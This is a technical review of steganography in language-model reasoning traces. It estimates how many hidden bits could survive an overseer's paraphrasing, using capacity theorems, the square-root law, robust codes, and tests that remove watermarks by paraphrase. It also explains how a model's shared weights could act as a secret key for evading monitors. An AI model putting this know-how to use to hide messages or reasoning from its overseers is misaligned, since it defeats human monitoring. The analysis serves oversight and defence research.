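A language model that writes its own reasoning belongs in the last column. It has no earlier text to stay close to, so the I(U; S | K) term disappears, and the capacity is set by the weakest dependence between X and Y that the warden can achieve. Wang and Moulin proved that the warden's best attack on balanced choices is to flip each one independently with probability D₂. In the example where 10% of choices survive, scattered random redrawing is therefore the best attack for a warden that may change 45% of the choices. The other paraphrasing patterns in the earlier table change just as many choices but are less effective attacks.

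Perfect concealment under attack requires a secret key, although balanced choices need none against a passive warden. To withstand changes, the sender must use only texts that differ from one another in many places, and a warden who knows the code could notice that only those texts occur. The warden could also decode the message and remove it, which Wang and Moulin call a surgical attack. A key that randomly shifts the whole set of permitted texts makes every text equally likely again from the warden's point of view. For two-way choices, this takes H(D₂) key bits per choice. In the example, protecting 1.4 bits of message takes about 199 bits of key, and more general codes, which scramble the order of the symbols, would need about 1,245.

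These theorems assume that the symbols of the cover text are independent. Wang and Moulin call this a simplifying approximation, and it is a poor one for prose because each word depends on those before it.

### Short messages

Capacity describes what happens as the text grows without limit. *One-Shot Coding and Applications* (Liu, 2025) reviews results for a channel that the sender uses only once. The theory treats a whole text as that single use and does not assume that the text's parts are independent, so it suits a reasoning trace better than the classical theory does.

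The information density i is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the received text given what the sender wrote and its probability overall. The average of i is the mutual information. In the kilobyte example, the average is 1.4 bits and the standard deviation is 2.0 bits. In about a quarter of such texts, i is negative, which means the paraphrase is evidence against what the sender wrote. The fluctuations become small compared with the average over long texts, but one kilobyte is too short for this to happen.

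Liu and Li proved an upper limit on the error that the best scheme has to suffer. When the sender writes freely and the receiver knows the paraphraser, their result simplifies to

probability of error ≤ E[ 1 − 1 / (1 + L · 2⁻ⁱ) ],

where L is the number of possible messages and E is the average over texts and paraphrases. To send 20 bits with at most a 1% chance of error, the formula asks for roughly 6,700 choices, or 33 kilobytes. Dividing 20 bits by the capacity suggests less than half as many, about 2,800. The difference is the price of reliability in a text of limited length.

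The theorem guarantees that a good scheme exists, but not that it is the best possible. For one bit hidden in one kilobyte, it guarantees an error rate of at most 44%, hardly better than a coin toss, while the simple majority vote is wrong only 8% of the time. An overseer needs a limit on how well any scheme can do, which a standard result called Fano's inequality provides. If at most 1.4 bits of information can pass, no scheme can deliver a random 20-bit message correctly more than about one time in ten. That isn't reliable communication, but it is far better than guessing, which would succeed one time in a million.

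Liu and Li also dropped Moulin and O'Sullivan's assumption that the receiver knows which attack the warden chose. That assumption favours the sender. It is reasonable for a long text, which can begin with test symbols that reveal the attack, but in a short text these symbols take up too much room. If the receiver doesn't know the attack, the code has to work against every paraphraser the warden might use, and the bound on the error is multiplied by the number of representative paraphrasers needed to approximate all of them. For independent choices, this number grows much more slowly with text length than the error shrinks, so keeping the paraphraser secret protects an overseer mainly against short messages.

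### Staying undetected

Whoever reads the trace before the paraphraser rewrites it may notice that something is wrong. The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed measuring this risk by the relative entropy between ordinary texts and texts with hidden messages:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [ P(x) / Q(x) ].

P(x) is the probability of text x when the sender hides nothing, and Q(x) is its probability when the sender hides a message. A scheme is ε-secure if the relative entropy D between P and Q is below ε. D is zero only if the two distributions are identical. (This D is not one of the limits D₁ and D₂.)

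The relative entropy D limits how well any detector can perform. If a warden never accuses an innocent sender, it must miss at least a fraction 2⁻ᴰ of the hidden messages. With D = 0.1 bits, it misses at least 93%. But relative entropy adds up over independent texts, so if the warden examines 100 texts from the same sender, the total is 10 bits and the guaranteed share of misses falls to 0.1%. Wang and Moulin criticise a looser criterion of Cachin's, which requires only that the relative entropy per symbol shrink towards zero, because the total can still grow with the length of the text and the warden can then become almost certain whether the sender is hiding messages.

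This accumulation of evidence leads to the square-root law. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, states it for a cover made of n independent two-way choices, of which the sender uses about m for the payload. An ordinary choice takes the first option with probability p, and a choice used for the payload takes it with a different probability q. On average, then, hiding shifts the probability by (m/n)(q − p). For small shifts, the relative entropy of one choice grows with the square of the shift, so the total over n choices is proportional to

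n · (m/n)² = m²/n.

To keep this constant, m must grow in proportion to √n. If m grows faster than √n, a detector can reach any desired accuracy once the text is long enough. If m grows more slowly, every detector ends up doing little better than guessing as the text gets longer.

Suppose an honest writer picks the first of two wordings 70% of the time, while the choices that carry the payload are split evenly between the two. With the relative entropy kept at 0.1 bits, about 12 of 200 choices can carry the payload, or about 120 of 20,000, so a text 100 times as long can hide only ten times as much.

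The law does not require the choices to be independent. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, proved it for covers in which each symbol depends on the one before, though they still assumed that the sender's changes are independent. The experiments in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* used three real steganography methods, and Ker reports that the performance of the detectors of the time followed the law. Ker also showed that the key's length must grow at least in proportion to the payload, or the safe payload falls below the square root. If the key is too short, the sender has too few patterns of hiding places to choose from.

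*Covert Capacity of AWGN Channels under Average Error Probability* (Bouette, Luzzi and Bloch, 2025) applies the square-root law to messages that must also survive noise. In its model, the sender transmits a radio-like signal through random noise, and the eavesdropper receives the same noisy signal as the intended receiver. The number of hidden bits grows with √n, where n is the number of channel uses, so the number per use falls to zero and the paper studies the constant in front of √n instead. If the sender accepts a 10% chance of error and a relative entropy of 0.1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the paper's bounds give 48 to 51 bits over 10,000 uses and ten times that over a million. An overseer of reasoning traces has an advantage over this eavesdropper because the overseer can inspect the original text before the paraphraser adds noise.

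### When the sender knows what normal text looks like

The square-root law applies only when q differs from p. A sender who knows the exact distribution of ordinary text can match it, which makes the relative entropy zero for a text of any length. The capacity then grows in proportion to the length, as in Wang and Moulin's theorem. Ker doubted that anyone could know the exact distribution of real photographs, and Filler and colleagues thought perfectly secure schemes would probably never exist for complex covers such as digital media.

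Reasoning traces are different because ordinary text, for a language model, is the text the model itself would have produced. If the warden compares traces with that model's usual output, the sender can in principle match that output exactly, as the newer provably secure schemes do. The square root law offers no protection against such a perfect scheme. It still applies to a model that hides information clumsily, for instance by favouring certain words, and *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) calls it a robust guide for imperfect schemes.

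Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, measures information without a probability distribution. The measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a text. Shportko proved that if a sender rewrites a cover text to include a payload without changing its meaning, the text's complexity must rise by at least the payload's complexity, apart from a small logarithmic term. No computer can calculate this complexity exactly, so Shportko instead used a score based on how well language models predict the text. In a test on 300 samples from one hiding scheme, the score shifted in the predicted direction with p < 10⁻⁶.

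The reported test statistic of 5.11 is statistically significant, but it corresponds to an average shift of only about a third of a standard deviation. This shows a difference between groups but would be weak evidence that a single text contains a hidden message. The theorem also compares a text with the original that the sender altered to hide the message. When a model writes from scratch, using the payload in place of its usual random numbers, there is no original for comparison, and the text need be no more complex than usual.

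### Active wardens when nobody shares a key

A different square-root law limits senders who share no secret with the receiver, and this limit comes from the warden's alterations. The law builds on a channel described by Craver and colleagues, in which all permitted messages must look like fair coin flips. Their example was an animated background of rain in a video call. A program normally uses random numbers to place the raindrops, but a sender can substitute encrypted data, which looks just as random.

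If sender and receiver share a key, they can add ordinary error correction and disguise the result with encryption. Without a key, the warden knows the whole code, so to be perfectly undetectable the sender must use every possible string of coin flips equally often. The strings that decode to one message form a region around a central string. Always sending the central string would protect best against errors, but to look random the sender has to pick from the whole region. When the strings are long, nearly all of them lie close to the region's edge, where a few changes can turn one message into another.

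The formula of Craver and colleagues implies that a warden needs about five well-chosen changes on average to corrupt a 100-bit message spread over 10,000 coin flips. If the sender spreads the message over a million flips, the warden needs about 43. The number of changes grows only with the square root of the length, so the fraction of flips that the warden must change falls from 0.05% to about 0.004%.

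*A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) turned this into a general limit. If the two sides share no key, a warden can destroy the channel with a number of changes that grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. Spreading a message over a longer text therefore makes it more fragile, whereas redundancy makes it more robust in the 200-choice example. The result holds even for a message of fixed length, and even if the warden must make its changes at random. Li and Craver concluded that a warden could postpone the first key exchange indefinitely with a vanishingly small error rate. They also questioned whether a supraliminal channel, one that the warden can read but not alter, could physically exist.

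The law stops applying once the two sides share a key. A model has the same weights when it writes its reasoning and when it reads it back, so anything it learned in training that the paraphraser lacks could serve as the key. An overseer with access to the weights also has that information, but would have to find it among billions of numbers. Two separately trained models that have never exchanged a secret are much closer to the situation Li and Craver describe.

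## Proofs on whether a hidden mark can survive rewriting

Cryptographers have proved that a hidden message can survive an attacker's changes when the altered text has to stay close to the sender's text. Another proof shows that an attacker can remove any hidden mark when the altered text only has to be as good an answer to the same question.

Much of this work is about watermarks, which only need to be detectable. That makes them the easiest hidden messages to preserve, so a rewrite that removes all evidence of a watermark would also destroy a longer message.

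### What a bounded warden has to leave

Hopper and colleagues formalised the active warden in the original 2002 version of their paper. They describe the warden's limits as a list of permitted replacements: the warden may replace text x with text y only if the pair (x, y) is on the list. The outcome depends on one number, which they call the obfuscation probability. For each possible y, add up the probabilities of all the ordinary texts that the warden may replace with it. The largest of these sums is

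δ = max over y of Σ Pr(x).

If δ is 1, the warden can pass on the same y whatever the sender writes, so no hidden message gets through. If δ is below 1, a hidden message can get through if the sender and receiver share a key and can both rerun the process that generates ordinary texts. A language model that reads its own output can easily rerun this process. In the 2009 version, Hopper and colleagues proved that the rate can come arbitrarily close to log₂(1/δ) bits per text. No scheme designed to work for every source of text can reliably do better.

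This theorem covers paraphrasing if the list permits exactly those replacements that keep the meaning. Then δ is the probability of the most common meaning. In the example of 17 × 24 with four equally common methods, δ is 1/4 and the rate is 2 bits per step, which is the whole meaning share. If the model uses one method 70% of the time, δ is 0.7 and the rate falls to about 0.51 bits. The rate is the min-entropy of the meaning, so it is lower than the choice's Shannon entropy of 1.36 bits.

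The warden in this model is not allowed to drop or reorder texts. A paraphraser that merges two steps breaks this rule if each step is a separate text, but not if the whole trace is one text.

The 2002 paper also has a scheme meant for ordinary text such as email, but it assumes a much weaker warden, who must leave enough short runs of symbols intact. The paper measures this overlap as the number of runs that both versions contain divided by the number that either contains. A ten-word sentence has eight runs of three words. Changing one word in the middle destroys three of them and creates three new ones, which lowers the overlap to 5/11, or 45%. A full paraphrase leaves hardly any runs intact, far fewer than the scheme needs.

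*Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (Perry, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) calls a scheme weakly robust if it survives local edits that leave a given share of short runs of text unchanged, and strongly robust if it survives any paraphrase that keeps the meaning. Neither definition covers every edit the other does. For example, inserting "not" is a small local edit, but it changes the meaning, so it isn't a valid paraphrase. The paper presents a scheme of each kind. With the weakly robust scheme, recovery stayed at about 90% or more after changes to up to 20% of the text, while the strongly robust scheme withstood changes to as much as half of it.

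### Codes that look random

Error correction needs structure, and a warden who sees many texts from one sender may notice that structure recurring. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) avoids this problem with codewords that look random to anyone with realistic computing power who lacks the key. The key's holder can recognise them even after damage. As in other provably secure schemes, the codewords replace the model's random numbers, so the text looks like the model's usual output.

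Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the resulting watermark survives random substitution of any fixed share of the text's bits below 50%, and random deletion of any fixed share of the text below 100%. Both results require the text to have enough entropy, and the deletion result also requires it to have few repeated words. Christ and Gunn proved that a payload proportional to the length of the text can also survive the substitutions.

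Taken literally, this covers some very thorough paraphrases. Suppose that each word stands for one bit and a paraphraser replaces 90% of the words in place. As in the earlier example of 200 choices, 45% of the bits then flip, which is below the limit of one half. But the theorem promises success only for text that is long enough. The detector checks many secret relations, each linking t bits. If a share r of the words survives at random, a relation holds with probability

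1/2 + rᵗ/2.

With t = 3 and half of the words surviving, relations hold 56% of the time, and about 600 of them give a clear signal. If only a tenth of the words survive, relations hold 50.05% of the time, and an equally clear signal takes about nine million of them. A text cannot contain more independent relations than it has bits, so this detector would need millions of words, far more than an ordinary reasoning trace contains. Keeping the relations secret also requires t to grow with the length of the text, which weakens the signal further.

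Real paraphrasers also insert words, and they do not make their changes at random. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) constructs a watermark that survives insertions, deletions and substitutions up to some fraction of the text's length, even if an adversary chooses them. That fraction does not shrink as the text grows, but it can be small. It depends on the text's entropy rate, which is its entropy as a share of the maximum the vocabulary allows. Halving the entropy rate cuts the guaranteed fraction to a quarter.

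The fraction of edits the theorem allows is small. For a scheme with parameter α, the text needs an entropy rate of at least 6α, and the fraction of edits has to stay below α²/24. Even for text with the highest possible entropy, the theorem guarantees that the watermark survives only when there is fewer than one edit per 864 tokens. The watermark may survive more edits than this, because Golowich and Moitra were trying to prove that some constant fraction was possible, not to find the largest. But they describe replacing 5% of words with synonyms as easy for an attacker. They see robust watermarks as a measure against "honest" or "lazy" editors, since a determined editor could use an unmarked model instead.

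Their theorem also needs a vocabulary of more than 10²⁰ symbols, which would mean treating groups of tokens as single symbols. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) avoids this with binary codes that also withstand edits, though their security rests on a newer assumption.

Other results limit how much change any such code can survive. According to *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025), a watermark over an alphabet of q symbols cannot reliably survive changes to more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of its symbols, which is one half for bits. Replacing every symbol with a random one changes this fraction on average. In the same paper, cropping and resizing an image erased its watermark by flipping about half of the underlying signs, although the picture looked intact. Paraphrasing can likewise make changes to text that matter little to a reader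 but are too many for the code to correct.

The ceiling for deletions can be lower if the attacker can also encode messages. In *A Public-Key-Dependent Adversarial-Deletion Ceiling for Fixed-Alphabet Multi-Bit Pseudorandom Codes*, Dehmel and Li (2026) considered codes whose encoding key is public. The attacker encodes a different message and finds the longest sequence of bits that appears, in order, in both codewords. For long random strings, this sequence covers at least 79% of each. The attacker then deletes the other bits, at most about 20.7% of the total. The remaining string could have come from either message, so no receiver can tell which one the sender meant. Substitutions are less effective for this attacker. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) proves that a code can withstand substitutions in up to a quarter of its bits even when the attacker holds the encoding key, or in up to half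 if the receiver only needs to detect the mark.

The table compares the main survival theorems.

| Theorem | Changes it withstands | Does it cover a full paraphrase? |
|---|---|---|
| Robust steganography, general form | Any permitted replacement, if δ is below 1 | Yes, if the message is in the meaning |
| Robust steganography for text | Loss of a limited share of short runs | No |
| Pseudorandom codes | Random substitutions in under half of the bits, and random deletions | Only if the changes resemble random noise and the text is extremely long |
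| Edit-distance watermark | A small constant fraction of edits, even if an adversary chooses them | No |

### Removing a mark with a random walk

Somebody who wants to remove the watermark from an essay does not need the same essay in other words. Any essay that would get the same grade will do. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, turned this observation into a proof that an attacker can remove any watermark, given two tools. One is a quality oracle, which scores any answer to a prompt between 0 and 1. The other is a perturbation oracle, which makes a random change to an answer and has at least some fixed probability, ε_pert, of leaving the quality no lower. The attack works as follows:

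1. Score the watermarked answer.
2. Have the perturbation oracle change it, for instance by replacing a few words.
3. Keep the new version if it scores at least as well as the original. Otherwise discard it and try another change.
4. Repeat from the latest version kept.

This is a random walk over the acceptable answers. Each answer is a point, with lines connecting it to the answers one change away. The proof assumes that the walk can reach any acceptable answer from any other without passing through an unacceptable one, and that it does not get stuck in a regular cycle. Under these conditions, the probability of being at each point settles to a fixed value that does not depend on where the walk began. The number of steps this takes is the mixing time.

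In the earlier example of a kilobyte with 200 two-way choices, suppose each step picks one choice at random and redraws it. After 200 steps, about 37% of the choices are still untouched, and a receiver who doesn't know which choices those are could recover about 20 hidden bits. After 1,000 steps, 0.7% are untouched and the capacity is below a hundredth of a bit. If the quality oracle accepts only one change in ten, those 1,000 steps take about 10,000 attempts.

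The last step of the proof uses the fact that neither oracle depends on the secret key. Once the walk has mixed, its result therefore hardly depends on the key either. A useful detector rarely flags text like this, and if its false positive rate is ε_pos, the final text passes as unmarked with probability about 1 − ε_pos.

The main theorem guarantees only half of that, (1 − ε_pos)/2, after a number of attempts proportional to the mixing time divided by ε_pert. With a false positive rate of 10%, the guaranteed success rate is about 45%. The guarantee is halved because the theorem assumes good mixing only among answers of at least median quality, so it covers only walks that start from such an answer. If the assumption also holds for poorer answers, the success rate can come arbitrarily close to 1 − ε_pos.

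In Hopper and colleagues' terms, this attacker may replace any acceptable answer with any other, so δ equals 1 and their theorem also gives a rate of zero. Zhang and colleagues likewise accept that a watermark may survive an attacker who must stay within some distance of the original.

### What a defender could do with such a walk

An overseer of reasoning traces could also use the attacker's method as a defence. A perfect paraphraser preserves the method of solution, so if a model chooses between four ways of working out 17 × 24, the 2 bits in that choice survive. A random walk that mixes over all correct solutions removes those bits too, because it picks the method afresh. The overseer can still read the original trace for signs of trouble and pass only the altered one to the model.

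If the trusted model could write equally good reasoning from scratch, neither the walk nor the untrusted model would be needed. The walk is useful when the trusted model can edit and judge reasoning that it could not have produced. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on text. When the small model that made their edits wrote 40 news articles by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked model's text every time. But when a separate judge filtered its edits, the same small model removed three kinds of watermark with only a slight average loss of quality. Christ and Gunn similarly take the impossibility argument to mean that having a watermarked answer makes it easier to produce an unmarked one.

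The walk as described has one small leak. It never accepts an answer worse than the original, so the quality of the result still depends on the quality of what the sender wrote, and a sender could vary that quality to signal. An overseer could close the leak by using the same quality threshold for every trace.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a thought experiment that does not involve a walk. If a prompt has N good answers, the attacker adds an arbitrary mathematical condition that only one in N is likely to meet. A model that follows the instruction then has only about one answer it can give, so it has no freedom to mark it. The models of 2023 could not evaluate such conditions, and Zhang and colleagues did not propose this as a working attack. An overseer could apply a simpler version by requiring calculations in a fixed order and format.

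### How far real walks get

The proof does not establish how long mixing takes for real text. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested this by taking two answers to the same prompt, running a walk from one, and asking a language model which of the two the altered text came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only have guessed. The walks ran for up to 1,000 changes to single words, 150 rewrites of single sentences or 100 rewrites of the whole document. In 4,555 tests, Llama-3.1-70B identified the origin 98.8% of the time, and two stronger models resolved all the cases where it failed.

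This is good evidence against fast mixing, but it does not show that a watermark survived. The test only has to distinguish between two starting points, which takes one bit, and that bit can be in the content. Several of the walks consisted of repeated paraphrasing, and for those the result confirms that meaning can remain recognisable through 100 rewrites. An overseer therefore cannot count on repeated paraphrasing to destroy a message hidden in the meaning.

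Harel-Canada and colleagues also questioned whether models can judge quality well enough. They collected human verdicts on 795 altered texts and compared them with those of automated judges. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, had an F1 score of 77.4%. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds. Walks guided by a cheaper judge removed the watermark in 26.1% of cases on average, but the estimate fell to 10.5% after people checked whether the texts had kept their quality.

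A third objection is to the assumption that the walk can get from any acceptable answer to any other. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* through small edits. The versions in between would be muddled, so a strict judge would reject them, and the walk could not get from one story to the other. Allowing larger edits or a temporary drop in quality might solve this.

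These experiments covered three watermarks and relied on ten volunteer annotators. The judges used in the attack date from 2025 or earlier, and Harel-Canada and colleagues expect that better judges could make it more effective. Longer walks might also mix further, but one method took 213 seconds per step.

### Which assumptions fit reasoning traces

The general theorem of Hopper and colleagues fits paraphrasing much better than theorems that assume a limited number of edits, which don't apply when a paraphraser rewrites every sentence. Their theorem covers a warden, an adversary who can alter the text only within set limits, and a paraphraser is limited by having to keep the meaning. A model's weights could serve as the shared key. But the theorem proves only that a suitable code exists, and a model would still have to learn one.

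The island problem is worse for the walk in reasoning than in stories. To switch a trace from "340 + 68 = 408" to a method that gives "425 − 17 = 408", a walk that changes one number or sign at a time has to pass through false equations. A judge that requires correct arithmetic rejects all of them. However long the walk runs, it can then change only the wording around the calculation and not the method, so the 2 bits that survive a paraphraser also survive the walk. To remove them, the perturbation oracle has to replace whole lines of reasoning at once, which is close to solving the problem again.

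Quality is easier to judge in some traces than in essays. A program can check arithmetic or a formal proof exactly, so the quality oracle is a realistic assumption for these steps. It is much less realistic for a decision about which hypothesis to test first, or for an unfinished trace whose value depends on an answer the overseer does not yet know. Mistakes also accumulate. If one in every 100 accepted edits introduces an error, a walk with 1,000 accepted edits introduces about ten, and a single error can make the answer wrong.

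Text that leaves little freedom of expression is also hard to rewrite. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) reports that in preliminary experiments, paraphrasing often lowered the quality of such text, especially translations. It may also degrade tightly constrained reasoning. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a prompt with only one good answer, such as a set of equations to solve in a prescribed format, leaves no room for a watermark. The steps that an overseer would damage most by rewriting therefore often have the least room for hidden information. Open-ended steps are the difficult cases, because a sender can choose among many acceptable meanings and no program can check whether a substitute is as good.

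## Experiments on removing watermarks by paraphrase

Experiments on watermarks give the most direct evidence of how much hidden information real paraphrasers leave in a text. Companies watermark a model's output so that they can later show where it came from, and Google and Anthropic have both said they do this (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, *SEMFIELD*, 2026). A user can try to disguise a text's origin by having another model reword it, so researchers routinely test watermarks against paraphrasers. In these tests, whoever holds the watermark's key is the receiver, and the paraphraser is the warden.

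### How a token-level watermark works

The simplest watermarks act on one token at a time. Before the model picks a token, a program combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to select a random part of the vocabulary, the green list. It then slightly raises the green tokens' scores, so the model chooses them more often. The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It reconstructs the list at each position and counts the green tokens.

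Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, express the result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If γ is 25%, an unmarked text of 200 tokens contains about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6. A marked text with 100 green tokens has a z-score of about 8, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

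Paraphrasing pulls the count back towards chance. Whether a token is green depends on the token itself and the one before it, so changing either one scrambles the result. But any pair that the paraphraser copies keeps its status. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that someone without the key would have to avoid every such sequence from the original, including sequences inside long words, which often consist of several tokens. A small surplus of green tokens then becomes visible in a long enough text. If green tokens are a fraction ε more common than chance, the text should reach a given z-score at a length of about

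T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²).

### Paraphrasing tests in 2023

Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked volunteers to rewrite watermarked answers to remove the watermark. The detector still caught most of the rewrites once it had about 800 tokens, at a threshold that would flag only one unmarked text in 100,000. By the formula above, reaching that threshold with 800 tokens requires about 31.5% of them to be green, compared with 25% by chance. In a passage of 200 tokens, the same share gives a z-score of about 2, half the threshold.

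They also tested two machine paraphrasers: GPT-3.5, with a prompt tuned for the task, and DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model that Krishna and colleagues had built for paraphrasing earlier in 2023. DIPPER has separate settings for how many words to change and how much to reorder. Krishna and colleagues had used it to evade detectors of machine-written text, and suggested that providers instead keep a database of everything their models write and compare suspect texts with it.

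After paraphrasing with either paraphraser, a random watermarked text of about 200 tokens still scored higher than a random unwatermarked one more than 85% of the time. For texts of 600 tokens, this happened more than 90% of the time. GPT-3.5 often summarised long texts instead of paraphrasing them, sometimes cutting more than half, which left fewer tokens for the detector to count.

Newer paraphrasers remove watermarks much more effectively. Gumma and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, rewrite whole documents and told it to avoid the original words and phrases where possible. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector for a green-list watermark then caught only 11% of one model's texts and 4% of another's. In the same tests, it caught 45% and 35% after paraphrasing by DIPPER. Even after the Qwen rewrite, a marked text scored higher than an unmarked one 76% of the time for the first model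 and 68% for the second. Some of the signal therefore survived, but detecting it reliably would take much more text.

### Payloads, and what bit accuracy means

A provider can use a multi-bit watermark to record which user requested a text or which version of a model wrote it. The watermark makes the favoured list depend on this payload. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier scheme, MPAC, in which each token helps to carry one small part of the payload, such as two bits. The program divides the vocabulary into four lists and favours the one whose number matches those two bits. The detector then checks which list the tokens for that part came from most often. The paper's own scheme, MajorMark, divides the vocabulary into one list per payload bit and favours every list whose bit has the payload's more common value. At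 least half of the vocabulary is therefore always favoured, so the text reads more naturally.

Researchers usually report how well such a payload survives as bit accuracy. To convert this into information, we can treat each payload bit as one use of the channel that flips bits. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *CORE-BREW*, use the same model for the individual tokens of a marked text. If a fraction a of the payload bits arrives correctly, n payload bits carry

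n · (1 − H(a))

bits of information. At 60% accuracy, each payload bit carries only about 0.03 bits, so a payload of 24 bits carries about 0.7. At 75% accuracy the same payload carries 4.5 bits, and at 90% it carries 12.7.

The conversion assumes that the payload is random, that the receiver misreads 0s and 1s equally often, and that errors are independent. Real errors may cluster. Suppose a paraphraser leaves one text in five untouched and completely scrambles the payload in the other four. Bit accuracy is again 60%, because guessing gets half of the scrambled bits right. But one receiver in five gets all 24 bits, so the average is 4.8 bits if receivers can tell which texts survived, and about 4.1 if they can't. For a random payload, clustering can only increase the information that the decoded payload conveys, so the conversion gives a minimum.

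Bit accuracy is also misleading without the length of the payload. An improved version of MajorMark, at its gentlest setting, read 97.8% of a 32-bit payload correctly from 500 tokens written by LLaMA-2-7B. With a 64-bit payload, accuracy fell to 87.0%. The two results convert to about 27 and 28 bits of information, so the text could convey about the same amount either way. Accuracy fell because the longer payload spread that information over more bits.

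A watermark can also lose information before anyone rewrites the text. In *StealthInk*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) put 24 bits into 300 tokens without changing the model's word probabilities on average. They read 92% of the bits correctly, apparently from unedited text, which is equivalent to about 14 bits of information. When Xu and colleagues tested StealthInk, its accuracy was 84% on Llama-3.1-8B but 49% on Qwen3-8B, no better than guessing. Low accuracy after paraphrasing is therefore weak evidence of the paraphraser's effect unless the accuracy beforehand is also known.

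Xu and colleagues tried several ways of damaging a 32-bit payload. Shuffling the sentences did little harm, since it breaks up only the token sequences that cross a sentence boundary. All four schemes they compared still recovered 93% to 97% of the bits. Altering 10% of the characters lowered accuracy to between 78% and 83%, because a misspelled word splits into different tokens. DIPPER also reduced the accuracy of all four schemes, and Xu and colleagues regard paraphrasing as a major unsolved problem for watermarks.

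### How much of a payload survives rewriting

*PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for payloads after rewriting. As in the provably secure schemes, the payload and a key replace the model's random numbers, so the word probabilities do not change. The detector adds up weak evidence for each payload bit over the whole text instead of deciding at each token. It read 99% of the bits in a 36-bit payload correctly from 200 unedited tokens, which amounts to about 33 bits of information.

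Guo and colleagues used an 18-bit payload in 200 tokens for their main test of rewriting. A Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote the text, and a smaller model from the same family helped read it. The attackers knew how the watermark worked but did not have the key and could not query the detector. The table also gives the information in the decoded payload, calculated with the formula above.

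| Attack | Bit accuracy | Whole payload recovered | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement of 10% of tokens | 98.4% | 84.8% | 15.9 bits |
| DIPPER | 90.8% | 37.8% | 10.0 bits |
| Redrawing words where the model was unsure (Smoothing Attack) | 85.2% | 22.7% | 7.1 bits |
| Paraphraser trained by reinforcement learning (RLCracker) | 84.2% | 21.8% | 6.7 bits |
| Masking and refilling the least predictable words (SIRA) | 80.9% | 14.5% | 5.3 bits |
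| Paraphraser trained on preferences to remove watermarks | 78.2% | 8.7% | 4.4 bits |

At about four characters per token, 200 tokens take up 0.8 kilobytes. The last four attacks therefore left between 5 and 9 bits per kilobyte, and DIPPER left more than 12. Roger and Greenblatt's schemes conveyed at most about 3 bits per kilobyte.

These figures are probably too low, because the errors cluster. If errors were independent, a bit accuracy of 78.2% would leave all 18 bits intact in only 1.2% of texts, but Guo and colleagues recovered the whole payload in 8.7%. Paraphrasing evidently damaged the payload much more in some texts than in others.

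The detector was more accurate on longer texts. At 5,000 tokens, it read more than 98% of the bits after each of the last four attacks in the table. That amounts to 15 or 16 bits in roughly 20 kilobytes, or about 0.8 bits per kilobyte. The 18-bit payload capped the rate at 0.9 bits per kilobyte, so this result doesn't show the most the text could have carried. A sender could instead divide the 5,000 tokens into 25 blocks and give each its own payload. At the rates in the table, between 110 and 180 bits would get through, provided the receiver could tell which block each passage came from.

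Another test by Guo and colleagues also suggests that the text could carry more than an 18-bit payload. With a 36-bit payload and some error correction, accuracy stayed above 85% after paraphrasing by DIPPER. That means at least 14 bits of information survived in 200 tokens, compared with 10 for the 18-bit payload. Both of DIPPER's settings were 20 out of 100, so the paraphrasing was fairly light.

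Much of the payload survived because the paraphrases kept much of the original wording. PURA can use a token as evidence only if the token and the two before it are unchanged. The four stronger attacks left between 29% and 37% of the evidence intact, and DIPPER left 40%. The paraphrasing model had instructions to preserve names, numbers, dates, quotations and technical terms, and to keep ideas in their original order. Reasoning traces are full of such material, which a paraphraser can't freely change if it has to keep the reasoning correct.

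Guo and colleagues showed that a payload's survival depends on which replacements an attacker chooses, as well as on how much of the wording survives. They gave an attacker access to the evidence that the detector derives from the key. The attacker changed 30% of the tokens, choosing replacements that pointed to the wrong payload. About 38% of the evidence remained intact, nearly as much as under DIPPER, but accuracy fell to 60%. At that accuracy, an 18-bit payload would convey about 0.6 bits, compared with 10 under DIPPER. Guo and colleagues found that errors from ordinary paraphrasers, which lack this access, favour neither the right answer nor the wrong one, so the surviving evidence can still add up.

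Most of these attacks paraphrased the text with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. A current model would probably leave less of PURA's payload intact, since Qwen3.8-27B removed much more of the green-list watermark than DIPPER did.

### Rewriting computer code

Code provides a cleaner test because two programs can differ in almost every detail and still do exactly the same thing. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) mark Python programs after a model has written them. A 24-bit payload identifies the model and determines details that don't affect what the program does, such as the style of the variable names or whether a comparison reads "a < b" or "b > a". An error-correcting code spreads the payload over the file, so it can survive a fair amount of editing. With the strongest error correction, they recovered the payload from 97.6% of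 files after renaming eight variables.

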